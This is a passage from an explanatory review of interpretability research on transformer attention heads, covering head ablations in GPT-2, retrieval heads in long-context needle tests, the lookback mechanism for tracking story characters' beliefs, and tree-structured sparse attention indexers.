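| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing L4H11 alone does little damage, as does removing the other 24 heads without it, but removing all 25 together reduces the model's copying by almost three quarters. L4H11 and the other 24 seem able to compensate for each other. Removing heads one at a time would have made L4H11 look unimportant, although it writes more strongly into the induction heads' keys than any other head.

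Removing the whole community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so these heads do more than copy random tokens. Wang didn't ablate the other four communities, which would have shown whether copying depends on this one in particular.

The result was just as clear in GPT-2 medium, at 93.4% against 2.0%, but not in every model. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing equally many random heads from outside the community destroyed 63.5% of the gain, so the 101.3% for removing the community means little. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the gain, against 2.9% for equally many heads from outside, but the community is too large for a separate control that removes the same number of heads from each layer.

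A group of heads can also look meaningful but do nothing useful. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads by whether they focused sharply on the same inputs. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing such a group did more damage than removing random heads. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, the grouping was statistically convincing, yet removing the group improved the model's predictions.

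### Chain, tree or network?

For a single prediction, the proposed nested-chunk circuit would form a small attention tree with two branches. One branch gathers the run of tokens leading up to the current position, the other gathers the run before the earlier match, and the induction head joins them. If a head like 13-4 collects the tokens one by one, each branch is a chain, and a head like 14-8 would make that chain shorter, with more branching. The evidence does not require a cache site for each chunk, so the tree does not have to share the nested shape of the data. The tested link from 13-4 to 14-3 is only one step in the tree.

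In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, 133 heads belong to one connected group with 717 links, far more than the 132 links a tree of that size would have. The heads also divide only moderately into communities, with a modularity of 0.283, where 0 means no more links within groups than expected by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found a hub, head L4H7, whose output overlaps with what many later heads use for their keys.

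A model can have many possible channels between attention heads and still use only a sparse tree of reads for each prediction. But weak coupling between heads gives one reason to doubt that long relays through attention alone are common. In GPT-2 small, 65% of head pairs are coupled less than chance through the value channel, which a later head would use to pass on what an earlier one had moved. This figure excludes relays that pass through a feed-forward network.

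The ablations also show that several heads can do the same job, which a drawing with one head at each node would not show. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trace this redundancy to the training data. When text has nested structure, separate passages carry evidence about the same hidden topic, and different components can learn to use different passages. Models trained on artificial nested data developed both induction heads and self-repair, as did OLMo-1B, which was trained on ordinary text. A model trained on data without nesting developed neither.

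Researchers have to measure a model's activity to see which channels it uses on a given prompt. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) measures how much one component's output changes the differences between a later head's attention scores. It uses differences because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds graphs of heads from their pairwise interactions and finds that the heads involved in transforming information are most widely connected in the middle layers.

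## Finding facts in long documents: retrieval heads, stored pointers and built-in trees

Language models often have to find one fact in a long document and repeat it. This task doesn't require a tree, because an attention head that locates the fact can fetch it in a single read. But researchers can study the task in large pretrained models, over distances of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Heads that copy the needle

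Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a needle-in-a-haystack test to look for the heads responsible for retrieval. They hid a sentence (the needle), such as a tip to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asked the model about the hidden sentence.

They count a head as copying a token if the model is writing a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ the set of tokens in the needle, the head's retrieval score is

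$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called every head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters, only about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything from the needle.

The score only records where a head attends, so Wu and colleagues also tested models with heads masked. A long-context version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 63.6 on the needle test with its 20 highest-scoring heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model they tested this way scored below 50.

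The errors suggest that different heads carry different parts of the needle. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads masked, it invented a fluent answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the Llama model, 12 heads were active on every needle, while others were active only for certain phrases.

Retrieval heads also matter when a model writes out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model wrote out its steps.

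| Heads masked | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| 50 retrieval heads | 22.1 | 26.1 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 2.0 | 24.8 |
| 50 random heads | 34.4 | 37.6 |
| 100 random heads | 21.3 | 29.3 |

In one typical error, the masked model had to add up the cost of shorts, pants and shoes, and left out the shoes. Masking 100 random heads as a control more than halved accuracy on GSM8K, but masking retrieval heads reduced it much more. On MMLU, accuracy in both retrieval-head conditions is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

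When the model answered MMLU questions directly, its accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 57.2% whichever heads were masked. So the model relies on retrieval heads much more for the same kind of question when it has to refer back to text. Direct answers to GSM8K can't be used for this comparison, because even the intact model got only 2.5% of them right.

### Later tests and newer models

The basic result has held up in newer models. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that 4% to 9% of their heads attended to the needle often enough to count as retrieval heads. Masking the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced recall of a random five-character code from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The result also held in Qwen2.5.

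It is less clear which heads belong to the set. Bayram compared two detection methods, one based on attention just before the answer and the other on attention from the answer's own tokens. In Qwen2.5, only 22% of the heads selected by either method were selected by both. *DySCO* (2026) uses another criterion, favouring heads that attend from the question to the relevant part of the context in realistic tasks, because heads chosen this way also work well on other tasks. Masking can therefore show that a set of heads is important without showing that the set is complete or unique.

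The set of retrieval heads can also change with the length of the text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identified the top 5% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images, and found that the sets at different lengths overlapped only partly. But masking the 58 heads found at 128,000 tokens reduced retrieval of both text and images to zero in much shorter inputs. Heads found at 8,000 tokens were similarly important in long inputs.

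*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures retrieval heads separately for each token the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Qwen3-8B used about 20 per step and 415 of 1,152 overall. Masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking the same number of heads with the best average scores. Lin and colleagues conclude that the active heads are irreplaceable, but their method gives these heads an advantage. It first runs the model to see which heads attend to the token it is about to write, then masks those heads and runs the same step again. The heads with the best average scores are a fixed set chosen from other examples, so they can't be tailored to the step.

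Other studies use stricter controls. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies counting items in long texts, selects heads on one set of inputs and tests them on another. It also compares them with random sets of heads matched layer by layer. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), which studies finding images, distinguishes heads that attend to the right image from heads whose output contains information about it. It removes a head's output instead of only blocking its attention, because a head with blocked attention still writes to the residual stream.

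Training studies give less direct evidence. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned models on three tasks that combine retrieval with reasoning, using either real or artificial long texts. Models trained on artificial texts did worse, but their retrieval heads overlapped heavily with those of models trained on real texts. Models that had learned more of the heads found in the real-text models did better on the real task. This correlation doesn't establish that the missing heads caused the worse results.

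In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers over the answers they gave with their retrieval heads masked. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of long-context tasks from 46.40 to 48.68, compared with 47.19 when they masked other heads instead. Qwen3-8B improved less, and at that length masking heads completely at random worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to Qwen3's less concentrated retrieval scores.

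The needle test also makes the search fairly easy, because the question usually repeats words from the needle. A head could therefore find the answer much as an induction head does. Real questions often require a model to work out which fact is relevant before retrieving it.

### A pointer to the right drink

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied a case where the model has to combine several pieces of information to answer a question. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other does. Suppose the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

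A head can't simply look for a drink, because there are two. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model solves this with two lookups, which they call lookbacks:

1. It marks every character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. It copies the marks of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they serve as an address. The coffee's own mark, "second drink", is stored beside them. The position of "beer" likewise receives the marks of Bob and the bottle.
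3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt. This second copy is the pointer.
4. Attention from the end of the prompt finds the drink whose address matches the pointer and fetches the mark "second drink".
5. That mark now serves as a pointer itself. A second lookup finds the drink with the same mark and fetches the word "coffee".

An induction head relies on a repeated token that is already in the text, but here the model has to create both the address and the pointer by copying the same information to two places. Storing addresses in advance makes sense because the causal mask prevents the position of "coffee" from attending to the question, which comes later.

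Prakash and colleagues tested this account with activation patching on 80 pairs of prompts per experiment. They describe the results mainly for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and also report results for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they located the information as follows:

| Layers | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers | their order marks |
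| 33–38 | drinks | the address and the drink's own mark |
| 34–52 | end of the prompt | the mark of the correct drink |
| after 56 | end of the prompt | the drink itself |

The most convincing experiment uses a second story, in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. The question is the same, but its answer is now the first drink instead of the second. The researchers copied the vector at the end of this prompt into the run on the original story. If the vector holds the word "tea", the model should answer "tea", but if it holds only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

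Patching after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. Patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The "beer" result is hard to explain if the vector simply carried the answer or if the patch merely disrupted the model.

To test the addresses further, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, which gave the same drinks different order marks, and copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" into the original run. The question still pointed to the second character and container, but that address was now at "beer". Patching between layers 33 and 38 made the model answer "beer", as predicted.

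They also changed the marks at the characters and containers. This switched the answer if they kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, but not if they let the model update those vectors. That fits the claim that the model copies the marks into both an address and a pointer. If both copies change, the two still match, and the model finds the same drink as before.

When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model seems to use a third lookback to give Bob access to her information. Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to patch both, which suggests that an address in one has to match a pointer in the other. They couldn't determine exactly what this lookback fetches, but suspect it is the order mark of the character being watched.

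These tests are strong evidence for the stored pointers and for the order in which the model uses them. The evidence on individual heads is weaker, because Prakash and colleagues identified the heads by comparing their weights with the directions that carry the marks. The stories contain only two characters, two containers and two drinks, and the researchers analyzed only prompts that the models answered correctly. A longer story with many similar objects might require a more elaborate scheme than marking items as first and second.

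### Why a head attends where it does

Patching tests one hypothesis at a time, so researchers need to know in advance what to look for. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that divides a head's attention score into parts.

Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. They label each feature by looking at the text on which it is active. One feature might be active on correct answers, another on names that follow "Aunt".

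Let the vector at the position doing the reading be roughly $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the vector at the position it reads be roughly $\sum_j b_j g_j$, where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are features and $a_i$ and $b_j$ their strengths. Before scaling and softmax, the attention score is then approximately

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j ,$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder misses. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can sort the terms by size and see which pairs attract the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between two features in adjacent layers. This shows what the head's attention was used for.

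In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. An earlier version of Anthropic's method showed only that the model copied "B" from the second option. The newer version shows that the model chose that option because a fairly small set of heads attends to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active. These heads tend to do this in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

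Suppose the "multiple choice" feature has strength 2 at the final position, the "correct answer" feature has strength 3 at option B, and the head's weights give the pair a value of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for B. If nothing else differed between the options and no further scaling applied, B would get about 20 times ($e^3$) as much attention as either of the others.

Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it at A or C. This changed the model's choice, which is causal evidence that the feature guides the heads. But the test doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The feature seems to combine the year with information from the question about the end of the war. The researchers couldn't trace this step further because the relevant inputs were in the part of the vectors that the autoencoder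 didn't capture.

The method also explains scores better than it explains attention. Softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to B partly because something lowers the scores of A and C. Researchers can find such effects by inspecting the other positions, but the method does not yet identify the important positions automatically.

### How deep is the hierarchy?

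Researchers identify retrieval heads by their similar behavior, without establishing which of these heads read each other's results. A needle test can't reveal much about this, because copying each token requires only one read. Lin and colleagues extended their test to HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts from different passages. Masking the heads that attended to those facts again greatly reduced performance. This shows that the model needs the facts, but doesn't establish that it combines them in stages. The model can also use text it has already written to connect one retrieval to the next, because it writes its answer one token at a time.

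The lookback mechanism has a clearer structure. Drawn as an attention tree, it has a cache site at each drink, where the marks of a character and a container come together. Another branch carries the matching marks from the question to the end of the prompt, and two successive lookups follow. The result is a short chain with a few side branches, which is as deep as the stories require.

None of these studies shows a deep tree of stored and recombined results in a large language model. The closest result is the relay that Jin and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. However, the model needed a small trained correction to follow long chains reliably, and the chains came from artificial programs.

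Deep trees may still exist in large models, and the available methods could easily miss them. Kamath and colleagues note that the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoid this problem by stopping at every layer to identify features, but each stop leaves part of the vector unexplained. Redundancy is another obstacle. In one of their examples, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to change the model's prediction. They needed fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that those heads normally compensate for the intervention.

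### Trees built into the attention

Engineers sometimes add a tree to attention to save computation. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to process a document grows with the square of its length. With a tree, the model can rule out whole stretches of text without checking every token in them.

Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, divide the stored tokens into small blocks and summarise the keys in each block. They then group the blocks into larger ones and summarise those, and so on. The search for tokens relevant to a query starts with the largest blocks. It keeps the fewest blocks that together account for at least a share $p$ of the estimated attention, then repeats this with the smaller blocks inside them.

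Take 64 earlier tokens in blocks of four, with $p = 0.8$:

| Step | Candidates | Estimated shares of attention | What the query keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 blocks of 16 tokens | 0.85, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | the first block |
| 2 | its 4 blocks of 4 tokens | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | the first two blocks |
| 3 | their 8 tokens | none needed | all 8, for ordinary attention |

With one summary per block, this takes 16 comparisons instead of 64. The system also always includes the first token, which many heads attend to by default, and the block still being filled.

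A simple average of the keys would make a poor summary, because one highly relevant token could disappear among irrelevant ones. The summary has to estimate how much attention the whole block would attract from a query $q$, which depends on

$$F(q) = \log \sum_{j} \exp\!\left(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $k_j$ are the keys in the block and $d$ is their length. Lufkin and colleagues approximate this curve with straight lines that touch it at a few learned reference queries, and use the highest line. Take a block with two one-dimensional keys, 2 and 0, and a query of 1. The true value is 2.13. The line from a reference query of 0 gives 1.69 and the line from a reference query of 2 gives 2.05, so the estimate is 2.05.

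They added this system to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and trained only the reference queries, on a billion tokens, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. With 16 reference queries per tree, the number of parameters grew by about 0.00024%. One version had six levels with blocks of four, so each block at the top covered 4,096 tokens. It scored 93.3% on RULER, a set of retrieval tests, while reading 1% to 6% of the stored tokens. Ordinary attention scored 96.0%. Differences on the other tests of reasoning, coding and long documents were within the noise.

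That is a small loss for such a large reduction in reading. If each of six levels kept 95% of the attention, only about 74% would be left at the bottom. Much of what the system discards must therefore matter little to the answer. A Nemotron model without position encodings lost more accuracy on RULER. The speed gains are estimates from a performance model, since Lufkin and colleagues have not yet released optimised software.

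The method in *Hierarchical Global Attention* (Woernle, Fedosov and Grinenko, 2026) requires no training. It summarises each block of 64 tokens by averaging the keys, with an adjustment for position, and can then search smaller groups inside the most promising blocks. On Qwen3-30B, its prediction error was within about 0.02 nats of ordinary attention's at most settings. It also found all three needles in a text of about 65,000 tokens while reading 1.9% of them, but three needles are too few to show how reliable it is.

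The success of these systems doesn't show that ordinary attention already worked like a tree. Lufkin and colleagues do see a hint of hierarchical structure in how slowly the number of important tokens grows with text length, but the tree in their system only helps a head search for tokens within a single layer. After the search, the head performs ordinary attention on the original tokens. The tree's inner nodes hold summaries of keys. Unlike cache sites in an attention tree, they never store partial answers for a later layer to combine.

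The engineers also chose the shape of the tree. Lufkin and colleagues built another version with a single level of 256-token blocks, and it performed about as well as the six-level version. Because the same frozen model can work with such different trees, neither tree is good evidence of how the model organises its own computation.
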